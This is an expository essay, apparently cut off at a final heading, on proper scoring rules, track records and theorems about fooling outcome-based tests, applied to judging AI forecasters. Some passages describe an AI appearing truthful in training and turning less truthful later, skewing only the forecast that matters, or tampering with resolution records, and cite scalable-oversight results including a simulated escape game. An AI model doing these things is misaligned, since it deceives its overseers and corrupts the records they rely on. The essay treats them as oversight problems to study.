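# Proper scoring rules and delayed outcome checks for judging better-informed AI predictors

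## The problem of judging a forecaster who knows more than you do

A proper scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. It is proper because forecasters get their best score, on average, by stating what they really believe. Meteorologists have used such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, organisers of forecasting tournaments adopted them later, and AI developers now use them to test and train language models. The rules are of interest for AI safety in large part because someone who understands far less than the forecaster can still record the forecast, wait for the outcome, and calculate the score.

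The judge is the person, institution or weaker AI model that must decide how far to trust a predictor. A better-informed predictor is a person or AI system whose probabilities are based on more evidence or better inference than the judge's.

Suppose an official in an agriculture ministry is deciding whether to buy grain early. An AI system puts the probability at 80% that a large exporting country will restrict wheat exports before 31 March, and attaches forty pages of analysis covering crop models, shipping records and the exporter's domestic politics. Buying early wastes money if the exporter does not restrict exports. The official must decide how much weight to give the 80%, but cannot tell from reading the analysis whether the crop models suit the region.

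Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, describes asking a commercial system how likely it was that US respiratory infections would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, and returned 7% with four reasons and 212 sources. Another company's system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a consistently top record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although all three could be making the same mistake.

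### Judging the argument and judging the record

The official can examine the system's reasoning or look at how its earlier forecasts turned out. Examining the reasoning gives an answer today, but the official must tell a sound argument from an unsound one in a field where the system knows more. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025), compares this to a student evaluating the teacher's solution. Checking the record requires no expertise in wheat, only a set of earlier questions with known answers and usually some patience. Huyen also uses chess to explain why results can be easier to judge than reasoning, since the strength of a single move is hard to assess but anyone can see who won the game.

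The outcome of a single forecast is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. An 80% forecast allows for the event failing to happen one time in five, so a miss does not refute it and a hit barely confirms it. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) described how, when politicians judge intelligence agencies miss by miss, critics blame the agencies for both false alarms and missed events, even where nobody could have predicted the event. Tetlock and Mellers wanted the rival political camps to agree on measures of accuracy instead. Any such measure requires a series of forecasts.

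### Why a convincing argument is weak evidence

The main reason to distrust judging forecasters by their arguments is that AI systems have become very good at winning arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, which used real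 money, AI raised more than three times as much extra for charity as professional canvassers did.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, which should worry the official. The total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the best-prepared debaters. An analysis with hundreds of sources also contains many checkable claims, so it may persuade the official whether or not its forecast is good.

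However, nobody in these experiments was in the official's position. The AI systems had instructions to persuade, the topics were policy opinions and a charity appeal rather than factual forecasts, and the listeners were paid survey participants who heard no opposing speaker. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers reached again five to ten months later, but that is little help to an official who has to sign a purchase order the same day. The safest conclusion is the narrow one that a judge's feeling of having heard a strong case is poor evidence that the case is accurate.

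Bringing in a second expert to attack the first one's case sometimes helps. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges but not weaker AI judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games that pit an overseer against an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were stronger by 400 points on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of that size means winning about ten games in eleven. Debate did best, at 51.7%. The other three games (finding the culprit in a party game, spotting sabotaged code and containing an AI in a simulated escape) had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%, and all four rates fell further against stronger systems. Encouragingly, more capable judges did better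 at debate, while more capable debaters did not.

### What reasons are still good for

Reasons do have advantages that a record lacks. The official can check parts of the analysis before anything happens, such as whether the shipping figures exist or whether the exporter restricted sales in the last drought. Reasons also show why a forecast came out right and when to stop believing one. If the 80% rests on a dry spring and it then rains for three weeks, an official who has only the number won't know to doubt it. A good record can also be luck, a point Astral Codex Ten makes about a contest of roughly fifty questions in which humans and AI systems finished close together.

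Checks of this kind catch a false citation far more easily than a bad weighing of forty true ones. Asking whether the reasons fit the stated probability doesn't help much either. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) examined the written reasons behind tournament forecasts and found that they fitted the probability in nearly every case, so that test would screen out almost nobody. It also found causal reasoning in 77% of the explanations but statistical reasoning in only 19%, so a judge who wants to know how often such events happen will frequently have to look it up. AI developers face the same problem when they train forecasting models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) notes that detailed and correct reasoning about future events is hard to find, which is a reason to train on outcomes instead.

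So the official can use forecasters' reasons to catch errors and to know when to revise, but their records are the better guide to whose reasons deserve the benefit of the doubt.

### Questions and resolvers

A forecasting record needs questions whose answers nobody can dispute later, and questions in ordinary language rarely meet that standard. "Will the exporter restrict wheat exports?" leaves open whether a new export tax counts. A usable version names the event, the deadline and the deciding source, as in "Will the exporter's official gazette publish, before 31 March, an order that bans or caps wheat exports?" Those details are the resolution criteria. A question resolves when someone officially records its answer, and the resolver is the person, sensor, document or model that determines that answer. Loose wording can also make forecasts less precise. The superforecaster who gave 5 to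 10% on respiratory infections gave a range because the question was ambiguous.

The resolver also needs information that the predictor did not have. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this difference. The predictor is a language model that is given only text from before the forecast date, and the resolver is a separate model that processes later news and records what happened, without access to the forecast. The paper contrasts this with the common practice of having one AI model grade another's answer from the same information, which can pass the grader's biases on to the model in training. A resolver makes mistakes too, but if it has no access to the forecasts, its mistakes are mostly noise. This holds only if the predictor cannot influence the resolver.

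### Scoring ten forecasts by hand

Counting how many forecasts were right is no way to judge a forecaster. An 80% forecast is neither right nor wrong, and a forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only near-certain events, such as the sunrise.

Scoring rules let a judge who knows less than the forecaster grade its probabilities against what happened. Let p be the stated probability, and y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all questions. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, or y·ln(p) + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p). Higher is better, with a maximum of 0 and no lower limit. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

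Suppose the official finds ten earlier questions of the same kind. The system gave a probability of 80% on five of them, and four of those events happened. It gave 20% on the other five, and one happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Number of questions | Squared error, each | Log score, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Happened | 4 | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 80% | Did not happen | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 20% | Happened | 1 | 0.64 | −1.61 |
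| 20% | Did not happen | 4 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

The squared errors add up to 1.60, so the Brier score is 0.16. The average log score is about −0.50. The system is also perfectly calibrated on these ten questions, meaning that events it gave an 80% chance happened 80% of the time, and events it gave a 20% chance happened 20% of the time.

A rival who knows only the base rate, that half of all such events happen, could say 50% every time. Five of the ten events did happen, so this rival is also perfectly calibrated. Yet the rival's forecasts are worthless to the official, because they never distinguish a dangerous season from a safe one. Calibration alone cannot separate the two forecasters, but the rival's Brier score of 0.25 and log score of −0.69 are both worse than the system's.

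A third forecaster might lean the same way as the system on every question but round each forecast to 100% or 0%. Two of the ten forecasts are then completely wrong, and the Brier score is 0.20, which is worse than the score for an honest 80%. The log score is minus infinity, because the forecaster gave zero probability to something that happened and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Turtel and colleagues, who train with the log score, keep their model's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999.

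### From rain to AI oversight

Brier (1950) proposed the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to fix an incentive problem at the US Weather Bureau. Under existing scoring systems, forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Brier's worked example uses ten real forecasts, with rain on three of the occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst) and gives twice the modern score. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42.

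A longer series of 85 forecasts did less well, with rain following only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more. Brier was clear that fixing this would not be enough, since forecasts can match the observed frequencies and still be of little use if they seldom come near 0% or 100%. He attributed some of the criticism of the new score to forecasters' disillusionment at learning how rarely they could predict rain with confidence.

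Psychologists later applied the method to politics. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) described a very large geopolitical contest in *Forecasting Tournaments* and presented such contests as a way to find out which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities, and on which topics. The scoring works the same way for people and programs, and by mid-2026 the best AI systems were forecasting about as well as top humans.

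The method is also relevant to the problem AI researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats a 2022 definition of this problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, and adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such protocols in production. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) proposes checking AI advisers against outcomes. It responds to the objection that people cannot grade AI advice on hard questions, given that in 2021 they could not tell which side was right in a dispute among researchers about how fast AI would take off. One of its suggested checks is to withhold all information from after 2020 and see whether the advisers make superhuman forecasts about the years that followed. The proposal concedes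 that an AI seeking human approval could appear truthful in training and become less truthful later. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) asks for AI advisers with good judgment even where feedback is poor or absent, but those are the subjects on which a track record is hardest to build.

### Four conditions

Outcome checking works only under certain conditions, and the wheat forecast puts pressure on each of them.

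A reliable judgment requires many questions. Suppose a second system also gives each event an 80% chance, but the events happen only 60% of the time. Over ten such forecasts, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more of the events will happen, which would make the system look like a good forecaster. Over a hundred forecasts, the chance that eighty or more will happen is below one in ten thousand. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and a hundred questions about a single drought provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

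The answers have to come promptly. The official will know about the export order by April, and can build a record on similar questions within a few seasons. Nobody can score the forecast about respiratory infections until 2040, when the system that made it will be long out of use.

Outcomes must be recorded honestly. A grain trader who stands to gain from the answer, or a developer who stands to gain from the system's good score, would have a reason to bribe the clerk who reads the gazette and enters "yes" or "no". A system with access to the database could change the entry directly.

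Finally, the predictor must not affect the result. Suppose the ministry believes the 80% forecast and buys early, the purchase pushes up prices, and the exporter restricts sales to protect its own consumers. The forecast then scores well partly because the official trusted it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* agenda still lists what to reward when a stated probability changes the probability itself as an open research problem.

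## What the mathematics of proper scoring rules guarantees

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the official in the agriculture ministry two guarantees. A forecaster gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes, and among honest forecasters, the one with better evidence has the better expected score. Both guarantees have short proofs for yes/no events, and the proofs make it fairly easy to see which assumptions the guarantees depend on.

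### Honest reports and the Brier score

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability q but can report any probability p. Its expected score is q times the score it would get if the event happened, plus (1 − q) times the score it would get if the event did not. A scoring rule is proper if, for every belief q, no report has a better expected score than p = q. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and the idea to Good in 1952.

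A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper may not reveal the probability a forecaster believes. One example is counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. This rule is proper because a forecaster who believes 80% cannot expect a better score than it gets by saying 80%. But it can expect the same score by saying 51% or 99%, so the official learns only which side of 50% it favours. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that several studies of AI forecasters report this count as "accuracy". They would accept it only as a sanity check.

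For the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score of a report p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Both sides expand to q − 2pq + p². The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so the report cannot change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The honest report is therefore the only one that achieves the best expected score, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

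Squaring the error matters because plain absolute error rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. The expected absolute error is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + (1 − 2q)p. This is a straight line in p, so its lowest point is at one end. A forecaster that believes 80% expects an error of 0.32 if it reports 80% and only 0.20 if it reports 100%. An official who paid by absolute error would receive only forecasts of 0% and 100%, and could not tell a mild suspicion from near-certainty.

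### A convex curve behind every proper rule

The Brier score is one of infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all have the same construction. McCarthy described it in 1956 and Savage in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the general, rigorous version, published in a journal in 2007. Count scores so that higher is better, and draw any convex curve G over the probabilities from 0 to 1, meaning a curve that never bends downward. When the forecaster reports p, draw the tangent to the curve at p. The forecaster's score is the height of that tangent at 1 if the event happens, and its height at 0 if it does not:

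Score if the event happens = G(p) + (1 − p) × (slope of the tangent)

Score if it does not = G(p) − p × (slope of the tangent)

Averaging these two scores with weights q and 1 − q gives the height of the same tangent at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so the forecaster cannot expect more than G(q), and it expects exactly G(q) when it reports q. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report does as well, and the rule is strictly proper. The converse also holds. Under any proper rule, the expected score of a fixed report is a straight line in q, and the best available expected score at each q is the height of the highest line there. The highest of a set of straight lines always forms a convex curve.

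The Brier score, with its sign reversed, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p). The log score comes from G(p) = p·ln(p) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which has the same general shape but becomes vertical at both ends. The two rules therefore penalize confident errors very differently.

| Probability given to an event that then fails to happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.30 |
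| 99% | 0.98 | −4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% on a wrong answer adds almost nothing to the Brier penalty, but it adds as much to the log penalty as going from 90% to 99%. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains this through the curvature of G, which sets the expected penalty for a small misjudgment. The curvature is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. The expected Brier penalty is about 0.00008, the same as for saying 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. The expected log penalty is about forty times as large for the first error as for the second.

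A judge who cares about rare disasters has good reason to prefer the log score to the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses gets a Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers their score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.1, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

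The log score penalizes predictors more heavily when the resolver makes mistakes. If the resolver records the wrong answer 2% of the time, an event with a true probability of 0.1% has about a 2.1% chance of being recorded as a "yes". The best report under any strictly proper rule is then 2.1%, because these rules reward honesty about what the resolver will record. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% for one automated way of resolving questions.

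Every strictly proper rule gives the best expected score to the true probability, but two such rules can rank wrong forecasts differently. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 51% has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 90%, while the 90% forecast does better under the spherical score, which is also strictly proper. A judge should therefore choose the rule before seeing the forecasts.

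### Why better evidence earns a better score

Suppose a forecaster with belief q is about to read new evidence. The evidence may move its belief up or down, but the possible new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must average to q. If they averaged to something higher, the forecaster should already have raised its estimate. An honest forecaster with belief q expects a score of G(q), and G is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a convex function at several points is at least its value at the average of those points. So the forecaster expects to score at least as well after reading the evidence as before, and under a strictly proper rule it expects to score better whenever the evidence could change its belief.

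In the wheat example, the rival who knows only the base rate gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. A forecaster whose evidence leads it to an honest 80% on half the questions and 20% on the rest expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The gain of 0.09 equals the variance of its forecasts around 50%. For the Brier score, the gain from evidence always equals the variance of the beliefs it produces.

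More evidence helps a forecaster only if it interprets the evidence correctly. If a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 60% of the time and 10% for events that happen 40% of the time, its expected Brier score is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by knowing nothing and always saying 50%. Scoring can reveal this overconfidence, which an official reading forty pages of analysis could easily miss.

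MacKay credits Murphy with a decomposition that shows where a forecaster's Brier score comes from. The score equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the questions, minus the forecaster's success in separating likely events from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for poor calibration. For the ten questions the official scored by hand, this is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.16. A forecaster can pass calibration tests without any knowledge, so the middle term is the one that reflects better information.

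### How many questions it takes

The informed forecaster will still lose on one question in five, so the official needs to know how long a record must be before the difference shows. Suppose the forecaster gives its favoured answer a probability of p = 0.5 + d, and is right to do so. When the favoured answer comes true, its squared error is smaller than the uninformed 0.25 by d − d². When it does not, its squared error is larger by d + d². Its average lead is

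p(d − d²) − (1 − p)(d + d²) = d²

The two possible results are 2d apart, so the standard deviation on one question is 2d√(p(1 − p)). The standard error of the average over N independent questions is that figure divided by √N. The lead equals two standard errors when

d² = 4d√(p(1 − p)/N), or N = 16p(1 − p)/d²

| Informed forecasts | Average lead over 50% | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
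| 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 9 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 29 |
| 70% or 30% | 0.04 | 84 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 384 |
| 55% or 45% | 0.0025 | 1,584 |

The smaller a forecaster's advantage in knowledge, the more questions it takes to show up in the scores. MacKay compares someone who knows the true probabilities with someone who is always ten percentage points off. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions and a 2% chance after 400.

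These numbers are minimums. At 29 questions the lead averages two standard errors, so it falls short of that about half the time, and an official who wants a clear result four times in five needs roughly twice as many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against normal-curve error bars below a few hundred questions, but here the normal curve is nearly right. It gives the informed forecaster a 2.3% chance of losing to the 50% forecaster over 29 questions, and an exact count gives 2.0%. Lucky guessing is a bigger worry. A forecaster who says 80% or 20% at random beats the 50% forecaster over 29 questions about 7% of the time, so an official who tries out a hundred such worthless systems should expect about seven of them to look informed.

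Comparing good forecasters is harder still. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus to test whether language models forecast better after seeing one another's reasoning. The smallest change in log score it could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, depending on the set-up. The four changes it observed were all 0.022 or smaller.

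### Questions that share a cause

The formula assumes independent questions. If the leads on any two questions have a correlation of r, then N questions carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions carry as much information as about nine independent ones. Adding more questions can't raise that number above ten, so the official would never reach the 29 needed to recognise the 80% forecaster. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes the extreme case, in which every question is a copy of the first and the rest add no information.

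*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect in ordinary language-model tests. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test is only as informative as roughly a thousand independent questions.

Forecasting questions can share a cause, which is harder to notice than a shared passage. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system answering questions in September 2024 about American politics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest system averages over both possible results. A system that treats one result as certain has about an even chance of an excellent score on the whole set, and if many systems compete, the top scorer will probably be one that treated the actual result as certain. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several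 periods with different starting dates, so that one election affects only one of them.

### Prizes for first place

The proof that honest forecasting is best assumes that the forecaster wants a good expected score, which is a different goal from coming first in a contest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast a single event whose true probability is 50%. One says 50%, one 90% and one 10%. The first is by far the best forecaster but cannot win, because one of the other two will be closer whether or not the event happens. Switching to 0% or 100% would raise that forecaster's chance of winning to one half.

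Contestants act on this incentive. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, run by the data-science platform Kaggle, described modelling the other entries and searching for the submission most likely to win a prize. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that tournaments on Metaculus also rewarded distorted probabilities, and that the scoring rule on another site, Good Judgment Open, was itself improper.

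Making a contest longer does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) studied one informed forecaster against rivals who say 50%. They proved that the informed forecaster can improve its chance of winning by moving its reports halfway towards 50%, even with arbitrarily many questions. In their example with 29 questions, saying 65% instead of 80% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.1825 but cuts the chance of losing from 2.0% to 0.2%. However, they also found that two contestants stay close to honest when each is sufficiently unsure of the other's forecasts and both have a real chance of winning.

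Even if every forecaster reports honestly, winning a large contest is weak evidence of skill. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 questions. With two entrants, the one whose typical error was five points smaller won about three times in four. With 300 entrants whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the hundredth best, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers, so their scores were close together, and some of the many weaker forecasters beat them by luck. The result depends on entrants making independent errors, which Aldous calls unrealistic, and it weakens when even the best entrants make sizeable errors.

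Witkowski and colleagues proved that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly the best strategy. They proposed a lottery in which each of n entrants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser scores entrants with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, then adjusts each entrant's chance by 1/n times the difference between their score and the average score of the others. An entrant's chance of winning then rises and falls with a proper score, so honesty is the best strategy. To make the best forecaster likely to win, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most. This version requires entrants to regard the questions as independent.

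The lottery discards a lot of information. With one entrant at 80% or 20% and another at 50%, the better forecaster wins each question's lottery only 54.5% of the time. By the two-standard-error test, it takes about 490 questions to separate them, instead of 29 without the lottery. Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of questions needed grows slightly faster than the number of entrants, and offered an alternative that needs far fewer questions but guarantees only approximate honesty. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, knew of no meaningful competition that had used either method, and proposed one without lotteries that compares each entrant with a weighted average of its rivals. It predicted later performance better than ordinary contests did, but they did not prove that honest reporting is an entrant's best strategy under it. An official who only wants good forecasts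 can avoid these problems by paying each forecaster in proportion to its own score, with no bonus for first place or for passing a threshold.

### Risk, outside stakes and effort

Paying in proportion to the score reliably encourages honest reporting only if the forecaster values each dollar equally. Suppose the ministry pays $1,000 times one minus the Brier score, and the forecaster's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the payment, so a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. If this forecaster believes the probability is 80%, they do best by reporting about 70%, because that makes the two possible payments more equal. The standard remedy, which Witkowski and colleagues credit to earlier work, is to pay in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. Anyone who wants the prize will want the highest chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk.

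Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper scoring rule stays proper after adding a payment that depends only on the outcome. A grain trader who will profit from an export ban, cannot influence it, and doesn't mind risk therefore still has reason to give the ministry an honest forecast. A cautious trader might report a lower probability of a ban than they believe, so that the forecasting payment makes up for lower grain profits if there is no ban.

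It is much worse for the trader to have a stake in what the ministry believes. The average Brier score changes so little near the truth that reporting ten points too high worsens it by only 0.01, which loses the trader $10 at these rates. If the trader gains $1 for every point added to the forecast, the most profitable lie is to report five points too high. Multiplying the ministry's payment by ten shrinks the lie to half a point but does not remove it, because a very small exaggeration still loses the trader almost no money.

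The rule also does not ensure that a forecaster gathers evidence. Evidence that would move the forecast from 50% to either 80% or 20% improves the expected Brier score by 0.09, which is worth $90. If collecting it costs $100, the forecaster will skip the research and honestly report 50%. The ministry can pay more, but it has to guess how much the research costs.

A predictor that chooses its own questions can get a good score with no skill. Always answering with the correct base rate b gives an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and about 0.01 for events that happen 1% of the time. In a comparison of seven language models, *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributed 85.2% of the variation in Brier scores to the questions and 0.5% to the models. The official should therefore choose the questions, require an answer to each one, and compare forecasters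 only on the same set. Meteorologists commonly divide each score by a baseline to adjust for difficulty, but Gneiting and Raftery point out that the resulting "skill scores" are generally improper.

### A trained model may not be trying to score well

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) states the assumptions behind the honesty theorem: the forecaster has explicit beliefs, it reports whatever maximizes its expected score, and its report does not affect the event. A human expert who is paid by the score may come close to meeting these assumptions. Whether a language model meets the first two is an open question.

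Developers train models on proper scores. The standard loss for training language models on text is the log score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld and colleagues note. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result that supports this practice mathematically, in which the settings with the best average score approach the true ones as data accumulate. But the result holds only if the model can represent the true probabilities and training finds the best settings. Real training stops at some model that scored well on the training questions. That model may have learned to estimate probabilities, or it may have learned habits that happened to score well on those questions and will fail on others. The theorem also does not show that the model has the goal of scoring well, or that it would keep pursuing that goal after training ends.

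The algebra behind the Brier score does not depend on the forecaster's motives. If q is the true probability instead of the forecaster's belief, the expected score is still q(1 − q) + (p − q)², whether the forecast came from a sincere expert, a neural network or a coin. The official can therefore measure how accurate a model was on the questions it answered, but the score cannot show that the next forecast will come from the same process. If a model forecasts accurately in every test and skews only the answer that the ministry will act on, its record will show no sign of this until that question resolves.

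## Theorems on whether an ignorant forecaster can pass a test by outcomes

Proper scores show which of two forecasters did better. An official with only one AI system to judge may instead want a test of past forecasts that real experts pass and frauds fail. Since the 1990s, economists have asked whether such a test can exist when the judge knows nothing about the process being forecast and the fraud knows how the test works. If the forecaster announces one probability at a time, a fraud can pass nearly every test a ministry might devise that real experts would also pass. Most ways around this result require too much of the judge or the forecaster. The main exception is comparing forecasters with one another.

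### How to look calibrated without knowing anything

The simplest test compares the average forecast with how often the events happened. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a recipe for passing it. The ignorant forecaster says 50% on the first question. After that, it says 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events that have happened, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than one half, so after 100 questions the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the observed frequency. After the first question, the forecaster is simply predicting with certainty that each outcome will repeat the last one. If the outcomes alternate, it still passes the test, even though every forecast after the first is wrong and its Brier score approaches 1, the worst possible.

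A calibration test is stricter, because the observed frequency has to match each stated probability separately. No deterministic forecasting method can pass it on every sequence. Suppose that events never happen when the forecast is 50% or more, and always happen when it is lower. Events forecast at 80% then never happen, and events forecast at 20% always do. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence, even one that reacts to the forecaster. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual set-up, in which the opponent choosing the outcomes sees everything the forecaster does except its random draws. The randomization can be slight, such as a choice between forecasts of 49% and 51%.

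Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, showed that N³ questions are enough for an ignorant forecaster to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, even in the worst case. With a thousand questions, the forecaster can guarantee an error of at most 0.1. If export bans happen at a steady rate, the forecaster can look calibrated much sooner by forecasting that rate every time.

The official might add further checks, such as calibration on even-numbered questions only, or on questions that follow two bans in a row. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of this literature, reports that a forecaster can pass any countable collection of such checks at once, including every check that a computer could run. The guarantee is only that, after a long enough time, the past forecasts will agree with the past outcomes, so the next forecast may still be far from the truth.

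### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration is one case of a much more general problem. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered every test that a judge decides after a fixed number of questions, using only the forecasts and the outcomes, and that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities passes with high probability, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that, for any such test, a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the events can randomize their forecasts to pass with 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

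The proof uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent that economists call Nature. Nature picks the sequence of outcomes, and the forecaster wins by passing the test.

1. Suppose Nature has to move first and announce the odds with which it will pick each sequence.
2. From those odds the forecaster can calculate the true probability of each event, given what has happened so far. If it reports these probabilities, it is in the same position as an honest expert, and it passes with at least 95% probability.
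3. Nature therefore has no announcement that keeps the forecaster's chance below 95%.
4. In a game of this kind, by a minimax theorem that the mathematician Ky Fan proved in 1953, whatever a player can secure by moving second it can also secure by moving first, if it may randomize. So the forecaster has a single randomized strategy, chosen in advance, that passes with 95% probability against every sequence.

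The second step relies on the requirement that an expert pass the test whatever the true process is. Mixing several processes gives Nature no advantage, because the mixture is itself a process that an expert must be allowed to report.

With a single question, this demand lets the judge fail only extreme forecasts. If the event happens, the judge can fail a forecast of p only when p is 5% or less, since otherwise honest forecasters would fail too often. A forecast of 50% therefore always passes. With five questions, a forecaster that always says 50% gives each of the 32 possible sequences of outcomes a probability of about 3%, so the judge could fail it on one of them, such as the one in which all five events happen. The ignorant forecaster then has to randomize its forecasts so that it is unlikely to fail whichever sequence occurs.

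Keeping the test secret does little to stop an ignorant forecaster from passing. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random draw from known tests. If each of those tests rarely fails a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then so does a test drawn at random from them. The ignorant forecaster must know how likely each test is to be drawn, because no single strategy passes all such tests.

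Waiting longer does not help either. *Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) considers a judge who can use an infinite record of forecasts, each about the next outcome only. The ignorant forecaster can still get as close as it likes to the honest expert's guaranteed chance of passing, provided the test is a Borel function. This very broad class covers any test a judge could define by counting outcomes and taking limits. If one accepts the axiom of choice, there are tests outside this class for which the result fails, but no judge could apply them in practice.

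Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 theorem covers a judge who sees more than the announced forecasts. The forecaster starts by handing over a complete theory, which gives the probability of the next event after every possible history. The judge may reject the theory at any later date, but only because of its predictions up to that date. For example, the judge cannot reject it today because of what it predicts will follow if the exporter bans sales next month. Under that restriction, an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that rarely rejects a correct theory, however much data the judge collects.

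### Demanding a complete theory in advance

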